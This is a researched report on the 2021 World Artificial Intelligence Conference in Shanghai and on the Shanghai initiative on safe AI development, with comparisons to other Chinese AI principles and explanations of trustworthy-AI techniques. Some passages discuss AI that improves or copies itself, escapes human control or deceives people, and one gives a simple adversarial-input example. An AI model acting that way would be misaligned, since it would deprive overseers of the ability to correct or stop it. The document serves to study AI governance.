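# The 2021 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and the Shanghai initiative on safe AI development

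## The July 2021 conference and its setting

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (世界人工智能大会, or WAIC) is a congress and trade fair held every year in Shanghai since 2018. The Shanghai city government hosts it with seven national bodies: the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator, the two national academies (one for sciences, one for engineering) and the China Association for Science and Technology. Their stated purpose, according to China Daily's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, is largely economic. They aim to bring together ideas, technology, talent and capital and to help build a world-class AI industry. The event has since gained diplomatic weight. Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the ninth edition in July 2026, according to specialists in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

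The fourth edition ran from 8 to 10 July 2021. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Global experts in the field of artificial intelligence gathered in Shanghai today* (2021) translates its slogan, 智联世界 众智成城, as "Intelligent Connectivity, Inspirational Cities". The working topic was how AI could help a city move its services, industry and daily life onto digital systems. Speakers mostly mentioned risk in passing while discussing this topic.

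### Format and figures

The pandemic had moved the 2020 conference online. In 2021 the organisers reopened the halls and kept the online streams. CGTN's *Live* (2021) announced that professionals could enter the exhibition a day early. Many foreign guests stayed at home. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's *2021 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Held in Shanghai* (2021) reports that Hong Kong's chief executive, Carrie Lam, spoke to the opening ceremony by video link, as did a director of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and scientists from five continents. People watching from elsewhere could use a phone app built like a role-playing game. Ma Dan and Zhang Chenlu's account of the first morning, which ran beside the speech reports of Ye, Gao and Ma (2021), described choosing a face and clothes for a 3D figure and steering it to a seat. Viewers could press a button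 to applaud. New features that year included simultaneous interpretation and an automatic filter for sensitive words.

The day after the conference closed, Ma and Ye (2021), in *上海再发邀请*, listed an opening and a closing ceremony, two plenary sessions, 11 themed forums, 14 forums for leading companies, 27 on research frontiers, 27 on the industry's "ecosystem" and 15 events off the main site. These add up to 98, but the organisers' final figure was 108 forums. Outside bodies did much of the organising. The conference office hosted a forum of academic association presidents, for example, but Tongji University organised it (Huang, 2021, *Tongji University organizes the AI Forum of Academic Association Presidents*). The face-recognition company SenseTime (2021) ran its own forum on 9 July. So a topic's place on the programme depended a good deal on whether a university, company or society wanted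 to organise it.

The fullest figures are in the World Artificial Intelligence Conference's own closing report of August 2021. The organisers counted 1,261 speakers, about 140,000 visitors on site and 383 million online views. The exhibition had 324 exhibitors on 40,000 square metres, up from 142 on 5,000 square metres in 2018. Only 16 of the 324 came from outside mainland China. The conference also held contests for algorithms, start-ups and young researchers' papers. The five winners of its top prize, the SAIL award, included a robot chemist from the University of Liverpool and a brain implant that surgeons can place without opening the skull.

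Press reports usually give 352 million views instead of 383 million. The lower figure was a running count from the final afternoon, 10 July. Ma and Ye date it to 4 pm, and SHINE's *WAIC 2021 closes with 352 million online views* (2021) dates it to 4:30 pm. Later streams and replays presumably account for the other 31 million.

Neither number is a count of people. The organisers attributed about 87 million views to a round-the-clock broadcast, about 130 million to "other activities" across the internet, and about 49 million to all the separate forums combined. The totals for 2020 are even less reliable. Wu Jincheng, director of the city's economy and informatization commission, gave 250 million in Shanghai Daily's *City to host AI meet in July* (2021), while the Xinmin Evening News page that carried Ma and Ye's report has 100 million. The figures are useful mainly for comparing one session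 of 2021 with another.

### How much of it concerned governance

The organisers published a chart of the ten most-watched sessions.

| Session | Online views |
|---|---:|
| Opening ceremony | 72,835,059 |
| Plenary on industrial development | 7,559,082 |
| Plenary on the frontiers of science | 6,063,428 |
| Digital health summit | 3,049,794 |
| AI governance forum | 1,479,177 |
| Forum on closing the digital divide | 1,259,296 |
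| Forum on data as a factor of production | 1,181,079 |
| Forum on digital education in the Yangtze delta | 1,026,834 |
| Forum on industrial intelligence in the Yangtze delta | 786,523 |
| Investment and financing forum | 752,795 |

The original chart lists names and numbers separately, so the pairing needs to be checked. The top three rows match the rounded traffic figures the organisers give elsewhere for the opening and the two plenaries. The pairing for the governance forum assumes that both lists run in the same order, which is likely in a ranking.

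On that reading, the opening ceremony had about 49 times the audience of the governance forum, which drew less than half a percent of all online views. The forum still did well compared with the others, with nearly twice as many views as the session on investment and, if roughly a hundred forums shared the 49 million views, about three times the average. The opening ceremony's larger audience also heard some discussion of governance, in a conversation on AI, human history and global governance between the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the computer scientist Harry Shum and the consultant Joshua Ramo.

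A plan for a ten-year field experiment with AI in Shanghai was announced at the governance forum on 8 July, according to Shanghai Daily's *Plan for AI pilot zone for Shanghai released* (2021). A Tsinghua University centre in the city was to run the experiment under the guidance of two municipal bodies, with first results due after three years. China Daily's *Shanghai unveils 10-year AI plan* (2021) listed the first test areas: help with medical diagnosis, wider use of QR codes, services for the elderly, and facial recognition. The plan was to put AI projects into ordinary use, watch for problems and public worries, and write rules based on the findings. The centre expected this work to help prepare for legislation on AI. Its director, Wang Youqiang, said companies were already active in all these areas and the centre would contribute a "systematic, scientific and neutral" look at the problems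 they had in common.

The 2021 conference included a Rule of Law Forum for lawyers. Cui Yadong's *Blue Book on AI and Rule of Law in the World (2022)* devotes a chapter to the speakers' views. Cui headed the Shanghai Law Society, which had brought legal questions to earlier conferences. It co-sponsored a youth forum in 2019 (NWUPL, *Vice-President Qi Si and others were invited to attend the Youth Forum*, 2019) and published an index of China's AI law at the 2020 conference (China Daily, 2020). On 9 July 2021, the society signed a contract with Springer Nature and a Shanghai publisher for an English edition of its yearbook.

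Trustworthy AI, meaning AI whose makers can demonstrate its reliability, fairness and other merits, was a newer subject. The city had named "credible AI" among the planned topics, and SHINE listed trustworthy AI and data legislation among the new themes under debate. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, and JD Explore Academy, the research arm of an online retailer, also jointly produced the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

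Several sessions dealt with data. Ma and Ye mention a forum on privacy computing, a family of methods for analysing data without exposing them. Judging by its title, the forum on data as a factor of production was about trade at least as much as protection. *China Establishes National Data Trading League to Maximise Use of Data* (China Banking News, 2021) reported that the Shanghai Data Exchange and exchanges from eleven other places founded the league at the conference on 10 July. Defence against hackers came up mainly in a keynote by Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360.

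Chinese officials use one word, 治理 ("governance"), both for governing AI and for using AI to govern, so counting sessions with "governance" in the title would overstate how much of the conference was about governing AI. The governance forum and the lawyers were concerned with governing AI itself. But *智能“头雁”增动能* (Zhou, Dong and Gong, 2021) used "AI + governance" to mean software that helped officials manage 3.4 million visitors to a light show on the Huangpu river, and SHINE's *Shanghai's e-governance platform highlighted at WAIC* (2021) was about a website on which residents could use 3,197 government services.

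The documents in the organisers' list of results are the white paper, the Law Society's 2021 yearbook, the field experiment plan and a model agreement for sharing open data. All four deal with the terms on which people should build or use AI, and none is a law. The rest of the list covers business: 26 industrial cluster projects, 11 showcase uses of digital technology in city life, and 155 signed projects. Ma and Ye put the investment in the signed projects at 110.7 billion yuan.

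### The opening speeches

Li Qiang, who later became China's premier, was then the Communist Party's secretary in Shanghai and so the city's highest official. Kankanews (2021), a Shanghai news site, carried the longest account of his speech, most of which was about growth. Li wanted AI to drive the city's digital transformation, and Shanghai to become the world's best testing ground for the technology. The city's AI industry had an output of 224.6 billion yuan in 2020, up 50 percent in a year, and planners hoped for 400 billion by 2025, according to Xinmin Evening News' *众多企业在上海跑出加速度* (2021).

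Li addressed risk in one sentence near the start, saying that people should embrace the trend warmly but also respond rationally to risks and challenges and "better coordinate development and security" (更好统筹发展和安全), so that AI would serve humanity. Li returned to the subject at the end of a list of tasks for the city. The list included open platforms, stronger research clusters, large-scale trials and, last, "safer agile governance" (更加安全的敏捷治理), under which Shanghai would develop its own model of regulations, standards and supervision and offer it to the world.

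Agile governance means writing and revising rules while a technology is still developing. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chaired the national expert committee on AI governance, explained the reasoning in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (He, 2021). Xue argued that China was now level with other advanced countries in AI and so had no proven rules to copy. It had first reacted to problems as they appeared, then tackled them in concentrated efforts. The agile approach was meant to limit risk without holding up innovation. It may not always be able to do both, and Li's speech, as Kankanews reported it, included no rule for cases where the two aims conflict.

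Li did not name a particular risk either. A Xinmin Evening News reporter who used the same phrase two days later mentioned algorithms that fail unpredictably, constant monitoring, and companies that might sell the data they hold. The city's English summary of the speech omitted the passage on risk but kept the mention of the testing ground.

Xiao Yaqing, the minister of industry and information technology, was even more one-sided in the published accounts. Zhou and colleagues reported his claims that China led the world in AI patents and was among the leaders in image and speech recognition. According to Kankanews, he closed by hoping that all sides would "discuss AI governance together and improve the environment for development". He presented governance there as one of the conditions for a healthy industry, as one would expect from the head of a ministry charged with promoting that industry.

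Two company founders said more about danger than either official. Ma Huateng of Tencent, which owns WeChat, said that more about AI is still unknown than known, and asked for AI that is knowable, controllable, usable and reliable. Zhou Hongyi of 360 argued that cities become harder to defend as they digitise, because there are more networks and data to attack and no clear edge to guard. Zhou wanted security to be a basic city service like water and electricity. Ye and colleagues noted that 360 was then building such a service with Shanghai's Putuo district, so Zhou was also promoting the company's own business.

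### Two terms: anquan and initiative

Li's "security" and "safer" translate the same Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), which means both safety (freedom from accidents and unintended harm) and security (protection against attackers and threats to the state). A Hefei company's exhibit at the conference involved both kinds of *anquan*. It was a monitoring system for a ski field near Beijing that, according to China Daily, watched for fires and dangers on the slopes as well as intruders.

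The context usually shows which meaning of *anquan* is intended. Zhou Hongyi meant defence against hackers. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市数据条例* (2021), the city's data regulation of that November, defines data *anquan* as a state in which data are effectively protected and lawfully used, together with the ability to maintain that state. Li's phrase, "coordinating development and *anquan*", is harder to interpret. It is a stock formula in Party documents, where *anquan* normally includes national security, so a listener could take it to refer to anything from a faulty algorithm to a foreign threat.

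Translators differ on whether to render 安全 as "safety" or "security". China's 2019 national AI governance principles ask that AI be 安全可控. He translates this as "security and controllability", whereas Cui's English edition has AI developing in a "safe, reliable, controllable" way. A reader who sees "AI safety" in a translated Chinese text from this period therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether its author had in mind what English-speaking researchers mean by it, such as systems that escape human control.

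An initiative (倡议) is a public call to adopt certain principles. A ministry, an industry association or a single company can issue one. It has no legal force, and usually nobody is responsible for checking whether its endorsers follow it. A company that ignores one risks some embarrassment but no fine. An initiative is looser than a technical standard, which sets requirements that a product can pass or fail. (Shanghai's mayor, Gong Zheng, inaugurated a committee for AI standards at the closing ceremony.) An initiative can show which principles its backers are willing to be associated with, sometimes years before anyone turns them into rules. The Shanghai initiative on safe AI development (人工智能安全发展上海倡议), announced at the first conference in 2018 and issued again in July 2019, is a document of this kind. The "safe" in its title translates *anquan*.

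In the summer of 2021, Chinese authorities were preparing binding rules, including data law, and in August they published draft provisions on recommendation algorithms. By December the basic structure of China's data law was in place, according to *大数据白皮书* (2021) from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank.

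## Safe development: what the Shanghai initiative says and when it was issued

The Shanghai initiative's backers announced it on 18 September 2018, nearly three years before the 2021 conference opened. They did so on the second day of the first WAIC, at a forum whose title means roughly "Attend to the safety of intelligence, guard humanity's future". Two newspaper reports support the date. He Wei (2018), in *Security paramount in AI field*, wrote on the 18th that industry experts and academicians had made their pledge that day. Shen (2018), in *憧憬人工智能的未来 不能忽视硬币的另一面*, published in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao on 20 September, also dated the forum to the 18th.

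The second announcement came on 2 July 2019, when a new Shanghai expert committee on the security of the AI industry, led by He Jifeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, issued the initiative at its founding meeting. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019) calls it the committee's "first initiative document" and does not mention 2018. The title is the same as in 2018, and the commission's list of eight aims includes all five that He Wei mentioned that year. The 2019 text is therefore probably the 2018 one, perhaps with changes, but neither account prints the full text.

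The new committee's members came from universities, research institutes and companies, and its secretariat was based at a cybersecurity institute. He Jifeng opened a worldwide call for papers and practical cases on AI security alongside the initiative, with results due at that year's WAIC.

No evidence has been found that the initiative was issued a third time, in 2021. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference's list of that year's outcomes omits it, but the list of documents ends in "等" ("and others"), so the omission is weak evidence. Business leaders from ten of the city's industries issued a different "Shanghai initiative" at the conference on 9 July, about going digital, according to Science and Technology Daily's *进入发展快车道,工业互联网安全已成刚需* (2021). They promised to build virtual models of design and production, make supply chains more transparent, and pool data and algorithms. Speakers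 at their forum discussed *anquan* ("safety" or "security"), but they meant the protection of industrial data and networks. Lawyers had issued another "Shanghai initiative" in 2018, on AI and the rule of law, so the short name alone does not identify the document.

### Machines that change or copy themselves

The eight aims are facing the future, people first, clear responsibilities, privacy protection, fair algorithms, transparent supervision, peaceful use and open cooperation. "Facing the future" contained the most unusual request. According to He Wei, AI practitioners had to make sure that the technology was "oriented to the future", with risk assessment and security oversight for "critical processes like self-improvement and self-replication of machines".

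Both processes undermine ordinary ways of controlling software. Engineers normally test a program and then release the version they tested, but a program that can alter itself may no longer be the version that passed. If the alterations also make it better at altering itself, it could change faster than anyone can test it. Replication makes a program harder to shut down, because turning off one machine achieves little when copies are running on others. Researchers who write in English discuss both dangers as loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop a system. He Wei's summary does not include that phrase, but it is hard to see why anyone would single out these two processes without having the danger in mind. Here, at least, *anquan* includes what English-speaking researchers usually mean by "AI safety".

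A laboratory would clearly breach the aim if it let a program rewrite or copy itself without anyone assessing the risks. Other cases are harder to judge. Software that tuned its own settings was already common in 2018, and computer worms had been copying themselves for decades, but the summary gives no threshold for separating harmless self-improvement from dangerous self-improvement. It also doesn't specify who should assess the risks or what should happen if they are high, so a laboratory could find a high risk, continue, and still have done what the summary describes.

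The forum spent more time on systems already in use. Shen's report begins with data mining, opaque algorithms and legal liability, and ends with the distinction between weak AI (built for particular tasks) and strong AI (with something like general human ability). Even that last part is mostly about jobs. "Conservatives" held that development must never go beyond what people can control, and wanted to slow automation in labour-intensive industries. "Progressives" thought the job losses were inevitable and wanted to share the new wealth so that every citizen could live decently.

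Shen set out an objection to the conservatives. A country that slows its own research may fall behind its rivals very quickly, so slowing down alone is dangerous. The same objection applies to self-improving machines, and anyone who asked a laboratory to stop after a bad risk assessment would meet it. Of the eight aims, only open cooperation offers a possible answer, because countries that agree to slow down together need not fear being overtaken by each other. Shen reports that the initiative's backers thought some dangers were visible but the response needed more thought and effort.

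### The other seven aims

"People first" (以人为本) is a stock phrase in Chinese policy, and almost any company could claim to comply with it. Neither account explains what it required of anyone.

For "clear responsibilities," He Wei describes a mechanism that uses both law and ethical norms to establish and share responsibility for AI security in different settings. Companies can divide responsibility among themselves by contract, but legislators and courts have to decide who must compensate someone outside the contract, so much of this request was directed at the state. Shen's example is a machine that acts on its own and damages someone's property. It is unclear whether the owner is liable, because the developer's algorithm determined what the machine did. The aim fails if such a machine goes into use before anyone has settled who is responsible for the damage it causes.

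Under the initiative, AI must not undermine users' privacy or the security of their data. This falls mainly on companies that hold data, and a leak would be the clearest breach. The forum had in mind the subtler risk that a system could infer a person's habits or character by combining many seemingly unrelated fragments of data, even after the data's owner has removed the names. Shen cited Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data and profiled Americans by politics, religion, sexual orientation and drug use. The short list of principles leaves open whether a company breaches this aim when it guesses a customer's religion from lawfully collected shopping records.

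According to He Wei's English sentence on privacy, AI must also not undermine "technology roadmaps", which makes little sense. The *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines* (2019), which came out of that year's security and lawyers' forums at the conference, recommend developing AI that learns from smaller data sets. Perhaps the 2018 text contained a similar recommendation that was mistranslated.

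Designers and the companies that use their work are both responsible for making algorithms fair. A hiring program that rejects qualified women because a firm's past employees were mostly men would be unfair under nearly any definition. In less clear cases, people disagree over whether fairness means treating individuals alike or getting similar results for different groups. The published accounts do not specify which definition applies, so a company could pick whichever one its product meets.

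"Transparent supervision" could mean that regulators should work openly or that they should be able to see inside the systems they regulate. The forum's worry about "black box" algorithms suggests the second reading. Shen gives three reasons why outsiders cannot check an algorithm: its owner may treat it as a trade secret, the public may not understand published code, and even the programmers may be unable to explain a particular decision. Regulators can demand access to secret code and hire experts to read it, but neither step helps much if the developers do not know why the system decided as it did. A company that refused an inspector access would be in breach, but it might comply by giving full access even if it could not explain its product.

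People in the industry illustrated the problem with the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes that three "precogs" foresee. When the three disagree, the majority decides, and the system keeps the dissenting report secret. The hero needs that report to prove his innocence. The example works quite well as an argument for supervision, but it shows the easier version of the problem, because in the film an explanation exists and someone has hidden it.

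"Peaceful use" called for efforts to prevent "the abuse of AI technologies in military fields" from threatening global peace and stability. The experts from industry and the academies who made this pledge did not control any armed forces, though they could refuse to build certain weapons. Because the pledge covers only abuse, a firm that supplied an army with AI could say it was supplying legitimate defence, and only a case that everyone already regarded as abuse would be a clear breach.

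Open cooperation is even harder to violate, because neither account specifies what people must share. Speakers in 2018 interpreted it according to their own work. Irakli Beridze, who headed the United Nations centre for AI and robotics, took Xi Jinping's letter to the conference as a sign that China encouraged the sharing of critical AI findings. Yang Peng, a security manager at Tencent, wanted countries to coordinate technical standards and responses to cyber threats. Yang also described how Tencent used AI to catch fraud, which concerns *anquan* provided by AI rather than the safety of the AI itself.

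### Beijing's principles and the national ones

Two better-known Chinese lists of principles came out between the initiative's first and second issue. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which has fifteen principles, appeared on 25 May 2019. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and Tsinghua and Peking universities were among the endorsers. On 17 June the national expert committee on AI governance issued eight principles, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives in full. Shanghai's new committee reissued the initiative fifteen days later. The commission wrote that it had absorbed the consensus on AI security "at home and abroad", and the timing may partly reflect a wish to have a Shanghai text beside the other two.

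| Shanghai's aim | Nearest match in the Beijing principles | Nearest match in the national principles |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the future | Research on the risks of general AI and superintelligence | Research on future risks from more advanced AI |
| People first | Respect for human dignity, freedom and autonomy | Common well-being and human rights |
| Clear responsibilities | Developers consider risks and act to reduce them | Accountability for developers, users and beneficiaries |
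| Privacy protection | Informed consent and a way to withdraw data | Limits on collecting, storing and using personal data |
| Fair algorithms | Less bias, "as fair as possible" | No bias in data, design or application |
| Transparent supervision | Traceable and auditable systems | Gradual progress towards systems open to audit |
| Peaceful use | Avoidance of a "malicious AI race" | Ban on abuse and malicious application |
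| Open cooperation | Cooperation across fields and regions | Dialogue towards an international framework |

Most of the overlap is unsurprising, since by mid-2019 a list of AI principles without privacy or fairness would have been unusual. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, found that Beijing's principles closely resembled those of the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

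The military clause and the oversight of self-improvement and self-replication distinguish the Shanghai initiative from the other two lists, neither of which mentions military use. The foreign ministry's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), China's proposal for global AI governance, later addressed military use at national level. It calls on states, especially great powers, to be prudent and responsible with military AI.

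The three texts differ on advanced AI in a way that the table does not fully show. The Beijing text named artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which the Shanghai text did not, at least in the published summary. But the Beijing and national committee texts mainly called for research into future systems, while the Shanghai text called for oversight of two things a program might do, whatever its general level of ability. The Shanghai approach is easier to apply because an inspector can find out whether a program is copying itself without first deciding whether it is superintelligent.

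Shanghai's list is also narrower. It has no aim for employment, although participants at the 2018 forum had debated jobs at length. Beijing's drafters, by contrast, urged caution over AI uses that could have a huge effect on employment. Both 2019 lists also warn against monopolies over data and platforms. None of the eight aims directly addresses the power of internet giants, although Shen's report had raised concerns about it.

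### Does a list like this change anything?

An initiative is not binding, and Mittelstadt (2019) makes a good case in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that consensus on principles can mislead. Mittelstadt counted at least 84 public and private initiatives that list principles for AI, and compared these principles with those of medical ethics, which they resemble. Doctors share an aim and owe duties to their patients. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies that can hold them to account. In Mittelstadt's view, AI developers lack all of this, so their agreement on words like "fairness" may hide deep disagreement about what to do.

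The Shanghai initiative fits the description closely. According to the commission's account, the 2019 committee does advisory work, such as planning, evaluating major projects and researching new topics, and has no power to inspect or penalise companies. *From What to How* warns that without practical guidance companies may practise "ethics bluewashing", looking more ethical than they are, or "ethics shirking", doing less ethical work wherever they can get away with it.

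Defenders of such lists usually say they prepare for later rules, and the World Artificial Intelligence Conference's guidelines of 30 August 2019 give this view some support. The guidelines appeared eight weeks after the reissue and went much further on the aims that lawyers could use. They treat AI products as tools, with designers, producers, operators and users liable according to fault and hackers liable for hacking. Insurance could cover unforeseeable harm. For opaque algorithms, they recommend testing important applications, requiring explainable designs, and supervision by both companies and government. There is also a personal connection between the two documents, as a vice-president of the Shanghai Law Society attended the July meeting, where experts discussed a "legal support system" for AI security.

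The guidelines were still only proposals, without named authors, and they omit the initiative's two unusual items, military use and self-replication. They warn that algorithms which keep learning and evolving become hard even for their developers to explain, and that this can lead to "loss of control over technology". However, their remedies are the ones for opaque algorithms in general, with no special check on a system that improves itself. The reply therefore holds best for liability, data and transparency, where the law already had something to build on.

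Shanghai later adopted a binding regulation for promoting the AI industry, *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022). Article 4 repeats "people first" among the guiding principles, but the phrase is so common in Chinese policy that this is poor evidence that the initiative influenced the regulation.

### Loss of control at later conferences

Six years after the initiative, the city produced a broader document for a foreign audience, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). It came out at the conference that opened on 4 July, according to *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub* (Jin and Qian, 2024). Its first chapter is on promoting development and its second on safety. The safety chapter calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, for human decision-making and supervision, and for tests that depend on the level of risk.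 A government could use the testing provision to require checks on self-improving systems, but the declaration does not mention self-improvement, self-replication or loss of control. The dangers it names are mostly misuse by people, including hacking, disinformation, terrorism and the theft of personal data, and it also drops the military clause.

A year later, the concern was raised again in a WAIC 2025 keynote by Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had briefed the Party's Politburo on AI that April. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from an organisation that works on AI safety in China, reports that Zheng saw AI as already showing a capacity for self-improvement, which had been mostly prospective when the experts asked for oversight of it in 2018. He warned that once AI ran its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the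 boundaries of human forecasts and control". Only one slide of the talk covered safety and governance, but Concordia AI thought it notable because Zheng had not spoken publicly about such risks before.

Others shared Zheng's concerns. Li Qiang, Shanghai's Party secretary in 2021, returned as premier and argued that humanity should always control AI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, said in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) that general AI was arriving faster than expected and lacked the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. Just before the conference, Yao, Xue Lan and leading foreign scientists had signed the "Shanghai Consensus", warning that advanced AI may deceive people and escape their control. They wanted developers to give assurances of safety and countries to commit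 to verifiable red lines. They signed as individual experts, and the text commits no government.

The closest match to the 2018 request was a risk framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory released during the 2025 conference. Its red lines and early warning signs cover self-replication, "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D", and dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An accompanying technical report tested 18 large models against them. Together, the framework and the report supplied the thresholds and assessors that the initiative's published summary lacked. Nothing shows that the idea for the framework came from the initiative, and similar frameworks existed abroad by 2025. The framework was a guideline, so it set no penalty for developers who crossed its red lines.

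The conference organisers also issued a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in 2025, with proposals for risk assessment, shared testing and emergency response. Concordia AI was unsure what the plan would achieve, because it came out under the conference's name and no government body had publicly taken responsibility for implementing it. Companies' own safety commitments, which CAICT and the industry alliance AIIA updated at the same conference, were vaguer about which advanced risks they covered.

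WAIC 2026 ran from 17 to 20 July, according to Chen's *AI for good, co-creating the future* (2026). Researchers at Shanghai's Fudan University prepared a report on superintelligence, Yang and colleagues' *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), for a forum on the opening day. Its title refers to an age of artificial superintelligence, a subject Beijing's drafters had placed under long-term planning in 2019. The forum held two roundtables, one on ethics, trust and sustainable development and the other on helping countries build up their AI capacity, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026).

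## Trustworthy AI: the white paper and the companies' promises

The Shanghai initiative called for fair algorithms and transparent supervision but did not explain how to check a product for either. CAICT and JD Explore Academy took up that problem in the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, released on 9 July 2021, the second day of the conference. In the preface, they call turning abstract principles into practice "an urgent task that industry must quickly address". The conference promoted the white paper as the first of its kind in China. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later published an English translation. The OECD's register entry, *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025), lists it under the industry ministry and marks it as non-binding.

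CAICT and JD define trustworthy AI by five characteristics, which Matt Sheehan translated in *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), an article for MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. Each characteristic corresponds to one of the five main risks that He reported from the white paper.

| Risk | Characteristic that answers it | Usual means |
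|---|---|---|
| Insecure algorithms | Reliable and controllable | Robustness testing |
| Opaque models | Transparent and explainable | Explanation methods |
| Privacy leaks | Data protection | Federated learning, differential privacy |
| Unclear liability | Delineation of responsibility | Law, contracts, insurance |
| Biased decisions learned from data | Diversity and inclusiveness | Fairness measures |

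Engineers can work on every row except liability, which helps to explain why a largely technical document ends up recommending new laws.

### How the techniques work

Robustness testing means looking for small changes to an input that make a program fail. Suppose a program checks a face by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adding up the results, and accepts any face that scores above zero. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the score, adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 to the total, so a stranger who scored −0.8 now gets in with 0.2. Modern networks are far more complicated, but many tiny changes can add up in much the same way. Attacks can also use physical objects. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a set of CAICT slides (Wang, 2023), mentions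 a report that the company RealAI unlocked 19 phones with specially made glasses.

A tester sets a limit on the size of the change, searches for the most damaging change within it, and counts how often the program still gets the answer right. A failure proves that a change within the limit can cause an error, but a pass is weaker evidence because a better search might have found such a change.

Explanation methods are meant to show which parts of the input led to a decision. One common method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. Suppose a lender's model gives an average applicant a 40 percent chance of approval. Including only a particular applicant's income raises the figure to 60 percent, including only the postcode raises it to 50, and including both raises it to 90. Income adds 20 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 30. The postcode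 adds 10 or 30, which averages 20. The two shares add up to the whole rise of 50 points. The applicant can see from this that the postcode mattered, but not why or whether it should have.

Fairness measures, which compare results between groups, can conflict. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, a perfect hiring program picks exactly those 80 people. It treats qualified men and women alike, but it selects 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. To equalise the selection rates while still selecting 80 people, it would have to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. A certificate of fairness therefore means little unless it states which measure was used.

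Federated learning lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their records. For example, a coordinator sends several hospitals a copy of the same model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records and returns only the changes to the model. The coordinator averages these changes, usually giving a hospital with 3,000 patients three times the weight of one with 1,000, and sends out the improved model for another round. Someone who studies the changes can still sometimes work out what was in the records.

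### Differential privacy, with numbers

Differential privacy addresses that leak by adding randomness. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. When ε is zero, one person's record makes no difference to the result, so the result contains no information about anyone. As ε grows, the result may depend more on a single person's record.

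The oldest example is a survey technique called randomised response. An employer asks workers whether they have ever padded an expenses claim, and each worker tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, the worker answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the worker tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A worker who has padded a claim therefore has a three in four chance of answering "yes", compared with one in four for a worker who hasn't. The ratio between those chances is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1.

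The employer should expect 300 × 0.75 + 700 × 0.25 = 400 "yes" answers, or 40 percent. Knowing the rules, the employer can subtract the 25 percent who would answer "yes" even if everybody were innocent, then divide by 0.5, the difference between 0.75 and 0.25. This gives the true share, (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 0.30.

In practice the coins will not fall so evenly. The estimate has a standard error of about 27 people, so it will usually be between 245 and 355, whereas honest direct answers would have given exactly 300. A larger survey gives a more precise percentage. With 100,000 workers, the estimate would usually be within about half a percentage point of the true figure.

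The worker who answers "yes" is only partly protected. An employer who thought there was a 30 percent chance that the worker was guilty should now raise that to 56 percent, because 225 of the 400 expected "yes" answers come from guilty workers. The employer has grounds for suspicion, but the worker can still plausibly say that the answer came from the coin. Cutting ε to 0.1 would make the answer almost useless as evidence, but it would also make the survey of 1,000 too imprecise to be useful, because the standard error would rise to more than 300 people. A company that advertises differential privacy therefore tells its customers very little unless it also discloses ε.

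The technique also does not prevent every intrusion that people care about. A study could protect its participants' data and still show that certain purchases go with a certain religion. A shop could then use that pattern to guess the religion of a customer whose purchases it already knows.

CSET's summary presents federated learning and differential privacy as ways to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks, but they do this only in part. Federated learning removes the central store of records that an attacker could steal, but it lets a malicious participant send in corrupted changes to the model. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can infer from published results but does not keep the attacker out of the server.

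### Law, insurance and general AI

CAICT and JD recommend more Chinese legislation on trustworthy AI and the development of commercial AI insurance. Besides compensating victims, insurance could encourage companies to test their products if insurers charged less for well-tested ones. Insurers would also risk losing their own money if the tests were poor. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, which were limited for AI in 2021, and a policy is of little use against a disaster too large for any insurer to cover.

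The remaining recommendation is, in CSET's words, "taking a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI)", meaning AI with something like the full range of human ability. It covers research that has not yet produced anything to test or insure. It does not call for a ban or a pause, and a laboratory could add a safety review, carry on at the same speed and reasonably call itself cautious. The Shanghai initiative's request about machines that improve or copy themselves had been more precise.

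### How Western is it?

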